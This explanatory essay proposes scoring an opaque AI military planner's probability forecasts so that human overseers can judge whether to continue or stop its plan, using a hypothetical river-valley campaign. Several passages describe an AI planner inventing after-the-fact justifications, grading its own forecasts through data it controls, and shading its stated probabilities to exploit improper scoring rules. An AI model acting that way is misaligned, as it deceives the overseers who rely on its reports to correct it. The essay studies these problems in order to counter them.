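# Scoring an opaque AI planner's forecasts of intermediate battlefield outcomes

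## Why score the forecasts of a plan nobody can check

Forecast scoring means recording the probabilities a source gives for future events, then judging the source by using a formula to compare those probabilities with the outcomes. Meteorologists have long judged weather forecasts this way, and forecasting tournaments use it to rank entrants. It may also help with a newer problem, which is how to oversee an opaque planner, an AI system that proposes military plans people can read and carry out but whose reasons they cannot check. Under the proposal, the planner must give probabilities for casualties, ground gained or lost and enemy reactions before each phase of the campaign. The overseers, who have the authority to continue, change or stop the plan, score those probabilities afterwards.

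In a hypothetical campaign, a commander is carrying out an opaque planner's five-phase plan to clear a river valley. The staff cannot follow parts of the plan, such as why it leaves only a thin guard on the valley's one good bridge. The enemy takes the bridge in the first phase. When the staff query this, the planner produces the explanation that the loss is part of the plan, because it will draw enemy units across the river into artillery range.

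That might be true. Commanders do sometimes give up ground deliberately. They may also accept a risk that turns out badly, which is no error if the risk was worth taking. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, while a successful plan may rest on spurious correlations. So losing or holding one bridge does not show whether the plan was good.

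The explanation does not help, because the planner could have explained either outcome. If the bridge had held, it could have said just as plausibly that the small garrison had pinned the enemy in place. An explanation should change the overseers' beliefs only to the extent that the planner is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. If the planner would describe the loss as deliberate 95 times in 100 whether or not it was, that description gives the overseers no evidence either way.

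Some evidence suggests that language models behave roughly this way. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Georgetown and New York University, cites evidence that these models fabricate justifications for their recommendations. The fabricated reasons tend to match what the user expects and may not reflect how the model reached the recommendation. The paper also cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. A fluent explanation of the lost bridge could therefore leave the staff worse off than no explanation.

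### What changes when the numbers come first

Suppose the planner had to state, before the phase began, the probability that the enemy would hold the bridge at noon on day six. If the aim was to lose the bridge, the answer should have been high, perhaps 85%. That would have left only 15% for keeping it, so the planner would have scored badly if the guard had held on. A story can fully account for either outcome, but the probabilities must add up to 100%, so the planner can no longer claim without penalty that whatever happened was part of the plan.

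Now suppose the planner had recorded a 10% chance of losing the bridge. The claim that the plan intended the loss doesn't fit that record. Either the planner misreported its estimate, expected its own scheme to fail nine times in ten, or came up with the intention afterward. The record is compatible with a weaker claim, that the planner thought the loss unlikely but had a use for it ready, as in ordinary contingency planning. The overseers can test that claim by asking in advance what the planner expects the enemy to do if the bridge falls. They can also test an explanation given only after the loss. If the planner says the loss will draw enemy units across the river, it can state a probability that they cross by a given date, and the next phase will show whether they do.

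If the planner gave an 85% chance that the bridge would be lost, and it was lost, that would count in the planner's favour as a forecaster, but it would not show that giving up the bridge was wise.

The overseers should conclude very little from the 10% alone. The invented campaign has four forecasts in each of its five phases. If all twenty concerned unrelated events with a true probability of 10%, the chance that at least one would happen is about 88%. Even a planner with perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore probably appear badly wrong at least once.

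The planner's 10% is more informative when compared with another forecaster's probability for the same event. Suppose an independent rival, forecasting the same questions, had given the loss of the bridge 40%. The rival gave four times as much probability to what happened, so the bridge's loss favours the rival by a factor of 4. Whether that is enough to make the overseers prefer the rival depends on their starting odds. If they initially thought the planner's probabilities were ten times as likely to be right as the rival's, the odds in the planner's favour fall from 10:1 to 10:4. They should still prefer the planner, but with much less confidence.

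These factors multiply. Three losses, each with the same pair of forecasts, give a combined factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 against the planner, which turns odds of 10 to 1 in its favour into more than 6 to 1 against it. If a position then holds, and the planner had given it a 90% chance of holding while the rival had given it 60%, the result favours the planner by a factor of 1.5 and the combined factor drops to about 43. The calculation needs more care when several setbacks share a cause. The overseers should decide beforehand how large a combined factor will require them to act.

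### Five terms

The argument so far has leaned on a handful of ideas from statistics, which are simple enough to state in words.

A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event that someone can later check, such as a 10% chance that the enemy will hold the bridge at noon on day six. "The bridge may come under pressure" doesn't qualify because it gives no probability and is too vague to check.

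A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it states the probability it believes, and a worse one when it states a higher or lower one. Under one common rule, where lower scores are better, a forecaster who believes 10% can expect a score of 0.09 for saying 10% and 0.18 for saying 40%.

A planner is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated planner gives each of twenty events a 20% chance, about four should happen.

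Sharpness is how far a forecaster's probabilities are from middling values, so 5% and 95% are sharper than 45% and 55%. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being sharp. If the enemy takes three in ten defended positions, a forecaster who says 30% for every position is well calibrated but doesn't help the commander decide which ones to reinforce. A planner might try to protect its score with forecasts like these, and the scoring has to account for that.

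A likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability another gave it. For the bridge, the ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4.

### AI planners in military use

The commander in the example is a little ahead of known practice. The clearest real case is Thunderforge, a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) describes software meant to draft operations plans, play out alternative courses of action in automated wargames and compare their risks. The US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to receive it first, and it was expected to support campaign development, among other work. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that both commands were using it by October 2026, and that planning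 teams in an independent test finished their mission analysis 36% faster with no loss of quality. This evidence is weak because the item relays promotion for an e-book from Scale AI, the company that won the Thunderforge contract, and doesn't name the organisation that ran the test.

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves and that commanders keep every decision. That assurance does not explain how a commander would know which options to believe. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give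 US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

US forces also used AI in the war on Iran to help rank targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Yet the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that give commanders ranked courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

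Armed forces that have tested AI planners have mostly measured speed and whether the plans look workable. In the second of the US Air Force's DASH experiments, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff needed some 16 minutes for three, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the machine plans would have worked. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that in the third experiment the Air Force rated 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the human ones. The officer in charge attached large caveats: the people were working on unfamiliar problems under deliberate stress, the winning company had reformatted the briefing material so that its software could process it, and none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

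A rating of 97% is a judgement about plans that nobody carried out, and the published results include no probabilities for what would have happened next. A tool could score very well on such a test and still give poor estimates of how often a thinly guarded bridge is captured.

### What scarce combat data do to a forecast

Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown give several reasons to expect poor forecasts from such tools. Wars are rare and the enemy hides its most valuable capabilities, so there are few examples to learn from. Models also tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Even weather forecasts, which draw on abundant measurements and well-understood physics, are reliable only about a week ahead, and human decisions offer neither advantage. The researchers are comfortable with predicting where a ballistic missile will land, but much less so with predicting an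 uprising. They also cite a review which found that few combat models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. Even so, they report that governments and companies have proposed using AI to estimate a course of action's probability of success.

Some of the uncertainty would remain no matter how much data anyone collected. A person who has flipped a coin thousands of times knows that heads has a probability of 50% but still cannot predict the next flip. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a related report published in April 2025 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classifies uncertainty about what the enemy will do as this kind. Air Force officials have had the same problem in wargaming. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how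 to incorporate" (quoted in Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

None of this rules out scoring. A forecaster who gives the coin a 50% chance of heads is right, and a long run of flips will show it. Irreducible uncertainty limits how close to 0% or 100% an honest forecast can be, and a planner that gives 95% to an enemy reaction nobody could foresee will tend to score worse for it. Scarce data arguably make it more important to score forecasts during the campaign itself, because a good record from peacetime exercises may not carry over. They also handicap the rival forecaster, who has the same few wars to learn from.

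The Georgetown authors would also rather a system report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with certain indicators than announce a 90% chance of an uprising, since a commander may take the announcement as a verdict. This is a fair concern about forecasts shown to a commander, but it applies less to forecasts recorded for later checking. Their recommendations partly support keeping such records. They want units to log how well these systems work, share the performance data with analysts and document flaws, though they do not specify scored probabilities.

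Pfaff is more sceptical. He argues that calibration and similar indicators suit systems that describe the present, and help least with systems that generate plans or predictions, whose truth nobody can know in advance and people may dispute even afterwards. He would have commanders judge whether the people and machines as a whole adapt well to their environment. His objection is strong for the enemy's intentions or the merit of a plan, but weaker for whether the enemy holds the bridge at noon on day six, which a staff officer can usually find out. His argument does cast doubt on inferring that a plan is bad because the planner forecasts badly, an inference that needs separate support.

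During the Vietnam War, the US military treated the count of enemy dead as a measure of progress. According to a history cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and only 2% of American commanders thought the count an effective measure of success. Forecast scoring rewards accurate predictions rather than high counts, but the scores will still be wrong if units in the field misreport casualties.

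### A proposal made of tested parts

No armed force is publicly known to score an AI planner's forecasts in the way described here, though a classified programme could exist. The procedure is a proposal whose parts come from other fields. Forecasting tournaments have used scoring rules heavily on political and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives a score of 0.086 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records, under the rule used in the example above. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

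Forecast scoring will not transfer seamlessly to a campaign. The usual methods for separating calibration from other qualities were developed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) notes that these methods do not carry over readily to questions on mixed subjects with different time horizons. A campaign's questions are mixed in this way, since a single phase may involve a bridge, a casualty count and the movement of an enemy reserve. There will also be perhaps twenty questions, whereas a weather service has thousands. And unlike the weather, an enemy can react to a forecast. If it learns that the planner expects the bridge to hold, it has one more reason to attack it.

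## Writing forecasts that a campaign can settle

The thirty-day plan for the river valley has five phases of six days each. The commander's one brigade enters from the west, takes the ridge above the near bank, crosses the river and captures a mill town on the far side. It then closes the pass at the northern end of the valley. The enemy keeps a reserve brigade behind that pass. The four forecasts before each phase cover the attacking brigade's casualties, the ground it holds, the enemy's reaction and one other condition the phase depends on.

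The overseers word all twenty questions so that "yes" means a setback. This makes the record easy to read, and a planner that is generally too optimistic will err in the same direction on every question.

| Phase | Own casualties | Ground | Enemy reaction | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the ridge (days 1–6) | More than 60 | Enemy holds the bridge | Part of the reserve brigade enters the valley | Supply road closed for 24 hours |
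| 2. Hold the ridge and shell the near bank (days 7–12) | More than 90 | Enemy holds the ridge's northern hill | Fewer than two enemy battalions have crossed the river | Fewer than 12 of the 18 guns can fire |
| 3. Cross the river (days 13–18) | More than 150 | Brigade holds nothing on the far bank | Enemy blows up the bridge | No floating bridge open to trucks |
| 4. Capture the mill town (days 19–24) | More than 120 | Enemy holds the town's crossroads | Reserve brigade counterattacks with two or more battalions | River crossings closed for 24 hours |
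| 5. Close the pass (days 25–30) | More than 80 | Enemy holds the pass | Another enemy brigade enters the valley | Neighbouring division has not reached the far side of the pass |

The overseers wrote each row just before its phase began, so the later rows reflect the loss of the bridge. If the guard had held the bridge, nobody would have counted the battalions lured across it. The entries are shorthand, so the next table gives the phase-one questions in full, each beside a poor version. The division is the headquarters above the brigade.

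| Poor version | Version that someone can settle | Source, and who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Will our casualties be heavy? | Between 06:00 on day one and noon on day six, will more than 60 of the brigade's soldiers in the valley die or enter the field hospital, from any cause? | Death register and hospital admissions, as they stand at noon on day nine; the division's chief medical officer |
| Could the bridge come under threat? | At noon on day six, will the enemy hold the bridge, with its own troops at both ends and none of the brigade's within 200 metres of either? | Drone images from 11:30 to 12:30 and a report from the nearest unit; the division's imagery officer |
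| Is the enemy likely to respond strongly? | By noon on day six, will at least 20 armoured vehicles of the reserve brigade have come south through the pass? | Satellite images and radio intercepts, as they stand at noon on day eight; the division's intelligence chief |
| Will supplies hold up? | Between 06:00 on day one and noon on day six, will the road from the depot to the ridge be closed to trucks for 24 hours in a row? | Logs of the two traffic posts; the division's transport officer |

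In a forecast question, words like "heavy" and "strongly" leave the answer to whoever is judging. "Could" is worse, because almost anything could happen, so "yes" is nearly always right. "Likely" makes the question about a probability, which no event can settle. These mistakes are easy to make. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) put 42 questions to AI models at 11 points early in the war on Iran. One asked whether the United States "could" deploy ground forces, and another whether Iranian strikes were "likely" to remain symbolic. They mainly wanted to study how the models reasoned, and they say the questions are not a conventional benchmark, but two researchers still had to read every answer and extract the probability by hand.

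Forecasts about territory need particular care because a place can be half captured, or captured and lost again. In the betting site Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, the place was one intersection in a Ukrainian town. It would count as captured if any part of it appeared in red by the deadline on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. A later recapture would make no difference. A negotiated handover would count only once Russia had actual control, not when it was announced.

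Careful wording did not protect an earlier bet on the same town. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that in November 2025 someone edited the ISW map to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the change coincided with the bet's resolution. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* reports that more than $1.3 million had changed hands on the question, which paid out as a "yes". Responsible Statecraft adds that the advance had vanished from the map by the next morning. ISW (2025) called the edit unauthorised in a statement that did not mention betting. It also said that the map does not show changes in real time, and ISW now marks when each day's version is final. A settlement rule should therefore name the final version of a source, and preferably a second source as well.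 The bridge question requires two sources, images and a report.

### Numbers instead of words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are worded vaguely.

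Their data were 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider category, as though the forecaster had used a verbal scale, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average score was 31% worse with two categories (roughly "we judge that it will" and "we judge that it won't"), 12% worse with three (such as low, medium and high confidence), and only 0.7% worse with the seven phrases that US intelligence agencies currently recommend.

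The best forecasters, known as superforecasters, lost far more. Their scores were on average 562% worse with two categories, 236% worse with three and 6% worse with the official seven. A few questions on which they were almost perfectly right probably inflate these averages, but the medians are still 142%, 55% and 1.7%.

So for ordinary forecasters, seven well-defined phrases do nearly as well as numbers. But Friedman and colleagues did not assign some people to use words and others to use numbers. The forecasters were volunteers, and the study did not include AI systems. They also made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, while the campaign's questions close within six days.

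Overseers also want numbers because they need to compare two forecasters. If forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of three equal categories, the planner's 10% and the rival's 40% for the loss of the bridge become 16.7% and 50%, and the factor in the rival's favour falls from 4 to 3. With two categories, both forecasts become 25%, so the loss no longer distinguishes the forecasters. Whole percentages are precise enough, since the people in the tournament chose multiples of five about three quarters of the time without being told to.

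### Thresholds, authors and conditions

The casualty question treats 61 casualties and 300 alike, so the overseers can ask for a whole distribution instead. The planner might give a 70% chance of more than 30 casualties, 25% of more than 60 and 5% of more than 120. The score for a distribution is also less sensitive to small errors. If a clerk enters two admissions under day seven instead of day six, and the total drops from 61 to 59, the yes-or-no answer changes but the distribution's score hardly does.

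Yes-or-no questions are easier to settle and to explain to a commander than forecasts of a distribution, and some questions, such as who holds the bridge, have no natural scale. All twenty questions in the invented campaign therefore have yes-or-no answers, and the planner adds a distribution for casualties. The overseers should set each threshold where crossing it would change what the commander does and where the answer is in doubt. If both forecasters give an event a 1% chance, it probably won't happen in a campaign this short, and the overseers will learn almost nothing about either forecaster when it doesn't.

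The planner is the best source on what its plan depends on, but it can score better by choosing easy questions. Overseers don't have that incentive, but they may miss the assumption that matters most, particularly in a plan they do not fully understand. A reasonable compromise is for the overseers to write the questions on casualties, ground and enemy reaction. For the further condition, the planner lists perhaps five things that must hold for the phase to work, and the overseers pick one and word it as a question. Two officers can then separately answer each question for a few imagined outcomes. If their answers differ for the same outcome, the question needs rewriting.

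Overseers can also ask about later phases in advance. Before phase one, they could ask for the probability that two enemy battalions cross the river by day twelve if the bridge falls, and the probability if it holds. The planner then has to predict what a setback will lead to before it has a setback to explain. Its forecasts must also be consistent. Suppose it gives a 10% chance that the bridge falls, a 70% chance of a crossing if it falls and a 20% chance if it holds. Its overall probability of a crossing must then be 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. If it gives 50%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

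Such checks may be worth having because AI models can give answers that are hard to reconcile with each other. All the models that Li and colleagues tested treated American strikes on Iran as imminent, but when a separate question mentioned sanctions and diplomacy, some gave a relatively high probability that Washington would prefer those.

Most conditional forecasts never settle. If the bridge holds, the 70% forecast can't be scored. The number of branches also grows quickly, since four yes-or-no results in phase one can combine in 16 ways, and the sixteen results from the first four phases can combine in 65,536. The invented campaign therefore scores forecasts that the planner makes just before each phase, when it already has the results of the previous one. The overseers add one or two conditional questions about the setbacks that worry them most, assuming that the planner can handle such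 questions sensibly.

### Sealing the forecasts, and what to do when orders change

A forecast is not much use if someone can edit it afterwards. The easiest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer derives from a file and that changes if anyone alters even one digit. An hour before the phase, a clerk hashes the planner's forecasts and sends the string to the division, which logs the time on its own clock. After the phase, anyone can hash the file again and compare the result with the logged string to check that the forecasts haven't changed.

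The clerk should first add a long random number to the file. Without it, someone who had the string and the rest of the file could find the forecasts by trying every combination on a laptop, since four forecasts in whole percentages allow only 101⁴ combinations, about 104 million. The clerk should process the rival's forecasts the same way at the same time, so that neither forecaster can copy the other.

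The file should also hold the questions, the settlement rules, the version of the planner and the information it had at the time. Li and colleagues kept the news articles they gave their models at each point, and included nothing published later. Without a record of the planner's information, overseers cannot tell whether a bad forecast came from poor judgement or from a report that never reached the planner.

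The officers who settle the questions must not see the sealed forecasts. An officer who knows that the planner gave the bridge a 10% chance of falling may read an unclear image as evidence that it did not fall. The commander can still see the forecasts, and may reasonably want to know the planner's casualty estimate before agreeing to the phase.

Changes of orders are harder to deal with. Suppose that on day four the commander pulls the guard off the bridge to reinforce the ridge, so the defence the planner was forecasting never takes place. Cancelling the question in such cases would remove the planner's worst forecasts from the record, because commanders often abandon positions that are about to fall. If the planner gave each of five positions a 10% chance of falling, and the questions about two that were about to fall are cancelled, the record shows no losses in three positions instead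 of two in five.

By default, a question should stand even if the brigade's orders change, and a position the brigade gives up should count as lost. The overseers can list a few exceptions in advance, such as a ceasefire or the brigade's transfer to another valley. Someone who has not seen the forecasts should decide whether an exception applies, and a cancellation should apply to both the planner and the rival. A change of orders that the planner recommended should never cancel a question. New orders may well call for new questions, which need fresh forecasts with their own timestamps.

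### How the questions compare with US doctrine

American staffs already write something similar, which they call "indicators". These are pieces of information that help show whether an operation is working. The current manual is *Operation Assessment* (2026), from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes procedures for all the US services and follows joint planning doctrine. An indicator must bear on an important question, be collectable at reasonable cost, change within a useful time and have resources behind it. It also needs a definition and a plan for who collects it, when and how, so that different observers would report the same thing. The manual quotes an Army analyst's warning that the junior soldiers who collect much of the data lack the assessors' wider view, so assessors must ask them very specific questions. The bridge question would meet these standards.

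An indicator has no probability attached, however. ALSSA uses "variance" for any difference between the actual situation and what the plan forecast. If the plan forecast that the bridge would hold and it falls, that is the same variance whether the planner gave the loss a 1% chance or a 45% chance. Friedman and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier doctrine, which told planners to find the options with the best chances of success but not necessarily to state those chances.

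The manual gives the example of a unit that moves into a new area and counts the tips local people give it about the enemy. An increase suggests growing trust. A later decrease might mean that trust is fading, or it might be good news too, because few enemies are left to report. ALSSA advises looking at related indicators, such as the number of clashes, to work out the most likely cause. That is sensible, but a planner could still explain almost any trend as success. Recording a probability beforehand, for tips and clashes together, would make that harder.

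In other respects forecast scoring fits the manual well. ALSSA describes a plan as a set of causal hypotheses and an assessment as a test of them. It also notes that assessment competes with other needs for drones and analysts, which is a practical reason to stop at four questions per phase. Its advice that the assessment plan should evolve with the operation fits less well. Staffs can add questions as the operation changes, but rewriting a question after the planner has answered it makes the score meaningless.

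### When the count is wrong

A forecast can be scored only if someone can find out what happened. CSET, the Georgetown centre, notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces, and that deception and sensor placement can skew the data they do get.

The best-known failure is the inflated count of enemy dead in Vietnam. Officers who did not report high numbers risked their promotion, according to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion, recalled that callers would tell him to make up a number after a battle, and he would eventually offer something like 250. In 1974 the retired general Douglas Kinnard sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in the war. Of the 64% who replied, 61% said the counts were "often inflated", according to Jones of the US Army War College.

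Moïse adds that total enemy losses may not have been exaggerated much, if at all, because bombing, shelling and disease killed many people whose bodies the Americans never saw, and these deaths roughly offset the invented ones. That would help a historian of the whole war, but not an overseer who has to settle a question about one battle in one week.

Estimates of how much armour and artillery NATO hit in Kosovo in 1999 differed widely. When the air campaign ended in June, the Pentagon said it had hit about 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, 220 armoured personnel carriers, and 450 artillery pieces and mortars. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the operation, compares these figures with later ones. In September a NATO team reported 93, 153 and 389 "successful strikes". Newsweek later published figures of 14, 18 and 20 from an inspection of the sites. The British government's answer to a parliamentary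 question, in Hansard (2000), partly explains the gap. NATO had physical evidence on the ground that 26 of the 93 tanks and self-propelled guns had been destroyed, 14 of them tanks, and that 12 of the 153 personnel carriers had been destroyed.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. A "successful strike" meant that at least two sources confirmed that a weapon had hit what looked like a valid target, even if the target was only damaged. The NATO team also found that some aircraft had struck decoys, or the same vehicle more than once. The team thought the Yugoslavs had removed damaged equipment, but the inspectors behind the lowest figures found no drag marks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* points out that those figures came from a working draft, so they are open to question too. The RAND study concludes that the damage was relatively modest.

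Suppose a planner had forecast whether NATO would destroy at least 50 tanks and self-propelled guns. The answer would have been "yes" by the June figures and "no" by the wrecks on the ground. The September figure could have supported either answer, depending on whether damaged vehicles counted as destroyed.

### What a wrong answer does to a score

Let *p* be the true chance that a position falls, *m* the share of real losses that reports miss, and *f* the share of positions still held that reports wrongly list as lost. Reports will then show losses with frequency

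*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

A proper scoring rule is applied to reported outcomes, so the forecast with the best expected score is *q*, the probability that the event is reported to have happened. If the reports are biased, a forecaster who gives the event's true probability may score worse than one whose forecasts are biased in the same direction as the reports.

Suppose that positions like the bridge fall 40% of the time, as the rival forecasts, while the planner forecasts 10%. With accurate reports, the rival's expected Brier score is 0.24 and the planner's is 0.33, so the rival correctly wins. Now suppose that units conceal half of their losses and invent none, so that reports show losses only 20% of the time. The rival's expected score is then 0.20 and the planner's is 0.17, so the planner wins although its probabilities are far too low.

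Honest reporting errors also distort a planner's score. If reports miss 10% of the events that happened and wrongly record 10% of those that didn't, events with a true chance of 10% will appear to happen 18% of the time, and a planner that correctly forecast 10% will look overconfident.

With so few questions, one recording error can matter a lot. If the bridge falls and someone records that it held, a factor of 4 against the planner becomes a factor of 1.5 in its favour, a sixfold shift.

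Routine checking can introduce bias. ALSSA tells staffs to look for obvious errors in incoming data, such as a casualty report far outside the norm. Such reports are often wrong, but if staffs discard surprising reports and accept ordinary ones without checking them, they favour whichever forecaster expected nothing unusual. Staffs that double-check a surprising report of 200 casualties should therefore also double-check some of the ordinary reports of 20.

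### Late answers and "not yet"

Accurate counts take time. In Vietnam, the daily figure for American deaths covered only those whose paperwork had already reached the office that compiled it. Moïse thinks President Johnson probably did not realise how far it often fell below the real toll. The South Vietnamese count for 1966 rose 26%, from 9,469 combat deaths to 11,953, once the Americans included men who had reached medical care before dying. (The invented campaign avoids this particular problem by counting deaths and hospital admissions together.) US intelligence first put North Vietnamese units in the South at 55,744 men for 31 January 1968, as the Tet Offensive was beginning. It raised its estimate for that date to 77,800 within a month and to 93,501 by July. The answer to a question about whether they exceeded 70,000 would have changed from "no" to "yes" after a few weeks.

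Waiting also means that the overseers must approve phase two without an answer to the phase-one casualty question, which settles on day nine, when phase two is already half over. NATO's revised count for Kosovo came more than three months after the bombing stopped, a delay much longer than the whole thirty-day campaign. A workable compromise is to enter a provisional answer at the deadline and a final one on a fixed later date, and to recalculate the scores if the two answers differ. The overseers then act on provisional scores, knowing that some will change.

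The staff should not record a "no" before the deadline just because the event hasn't happened yet. An event with a deadline can settle as "yes" on any day, but as "no" only when time runs out. Suppose ten positions each have a 20% chance of falling by day six, and one has fallen by day three. If the staff score only the settled questions, the rate of falls is 100%. If they count the open questions as "no", the rate is 10%, which makes a planner that gave low probabilities look better than it should. Both rates are misleading, so the staff should wait until day six to score the forecasts.

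Without a deadline, a forecast of a counterattack can never be proved wrong, because the planner can always say that the attack has not come yet. Li and colleagues dealt with this by giving each question at least a week and then labelling events by whether they had occurred by the time of writing. They note that a longer or shorter window might have changed some labels, and that an event not yet observed could still happen. In the campaign, "no" means only that the enemy had not come through the pass by noon on day six. The enemy may still come on day seven, and the overseers can ask about that before phase two.

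### Keeping the planner away from the answers

An AI planner will probably read the same drone images and intercepts as the staff, and it may well assemble the map they use. If the overseers settle questions from that map, the planner is grading its own forecasts.

This can go wrong even if the planner is honest. Suppose it wrongly judges that the reserve brigade is short of fuel. It will give a low probability to the brigade coming through the pass, and when a blurred image shows vehicles there, it will probably label them as something else. The forecast and the answer then agree because both rest on the same mistake, and the planner's score improves.

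People with a stake in the answer have done similar damage. In Vietnam, a programme to rate the government's control of each hamlet relied on officers whose careers benefited when their areas seemed to be doing well, and the ratings were often too high. The programme also left out some hamlets that the enemy controlled completely, because the government did not recognise them as hamlets. Reports could be missing in the valley too, since a unit that has just lost its position may be unable to send one. The overseers therefore need a rule for missing answers, and cancelling the question is a poor one. It would be better to count a position as lost if nobody can confirm by a fixed time that the brigade holds it, and to correct the entry if the unit turns up.

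For these reasons, the division settles the phase-one questions. It uses original images, logs and registers, and assigns the work to officers who have seen neither the planner's forecasts nor its reading of the evidence. The division, too, has an interest in good news, so after the phase an outside team should choose a few questions at random and settle them again from scratch. If the team often disagrees with the division, the overseers have to repair the reporting before they can draw conclusions from the scores.

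## Choosing the scoring rule

Once the division has settled a question, the overseers need a formula that turns the planner's probability and the answer into a score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review many such formulas in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Three of them suit the campaign, and for all three a lower score is better.

With *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome (1 or 0), the formula for the Brier score is

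Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for quantities such as casualties, where the forecaster states a whole distribution. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the forecaster gave to a total of *x* or less. Let *H*(*x*) be 0 for every *x* below the actual total and 1 from the actual total upwards. Then

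CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*

At each threshold *x*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the total be *x* or less?" The integral adds up these scores over all thresholds.

When the bridge falls, the planner's forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30, while the rival's forecast of 40% gets 0.36 and 0.92. The logarithmic scores differ by 1.39, which is the natural logarithm of 4, the likelihood ratio for the same event. Adding these differences over a campaign is therefore equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios.

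### Rules that reward honesty, and rules that don't

Suppose the planner believes that a setback has probability *q* but states *p*. It expects to score (1 − *p*)² with probability *q* and *p*² otherwise, which gives an average of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The planner's statement has no effect on *q*(1 − *q*). The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. The planner therefore does best by stating *q*, so the Brier score is proper. The logarithmic score and CRPS are proper too.

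If the penalty is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, without squaring, a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for reporting 100%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives this rule as an example of an improper scoring rule. Under it, a planner that estimated a 20% chance for every setback would do best to report 0% for all of them, and the commander would never learn about the risk.

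A subtler mistake is to report the planner's improvement over the rival as a percentage. *Forecasting* (2020) lists this "skill score" among the improper rules still in common use. Suppose the overseers divide the planner's Brier score by the rival's on each question and then average the ratios. If the planner believes that a setback has a 10% chance and guesses that the rival will say 40%, it does best by stating about 5%, because the rival's score is larger when the setback happens (0.36) than when it doesn't (0.16). Dividing by the rival's score therefore gives less weight to the planner's error when the setback happens. Subtracting one score from the other avoids the problem, since the planner's forecast can't change the rival's score.

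### The planner's record

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the planner gave each of the campaign's twenty possible setbacks a probability of 20%, including the loss of the bridge, for which the earlier examples used 10%. Those forecasts imply about four setbacks, but nine happened.

| | Number | Brier score for each | Logarithmic score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setback happened | 9 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
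| Setback did not happen | 11 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| **Result for all twenty** | 20 | **mean 0.31** | **total 16.9** |
| Expected if 20% was right | 20 | mean 0.16 | total 10.0 |

Both results are poor. Answering 50% to every question would have given a mean Brier score of 0.25 and a total logarithmic score of 13.9.

The overseers still can't tell from these numbers what went wrong. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that an observed score depends on the true probabilities, on how close the forecasts came to them, and on chance. A bad score in the campaign could therefore come from hard questions, bad judgement or bad luck.

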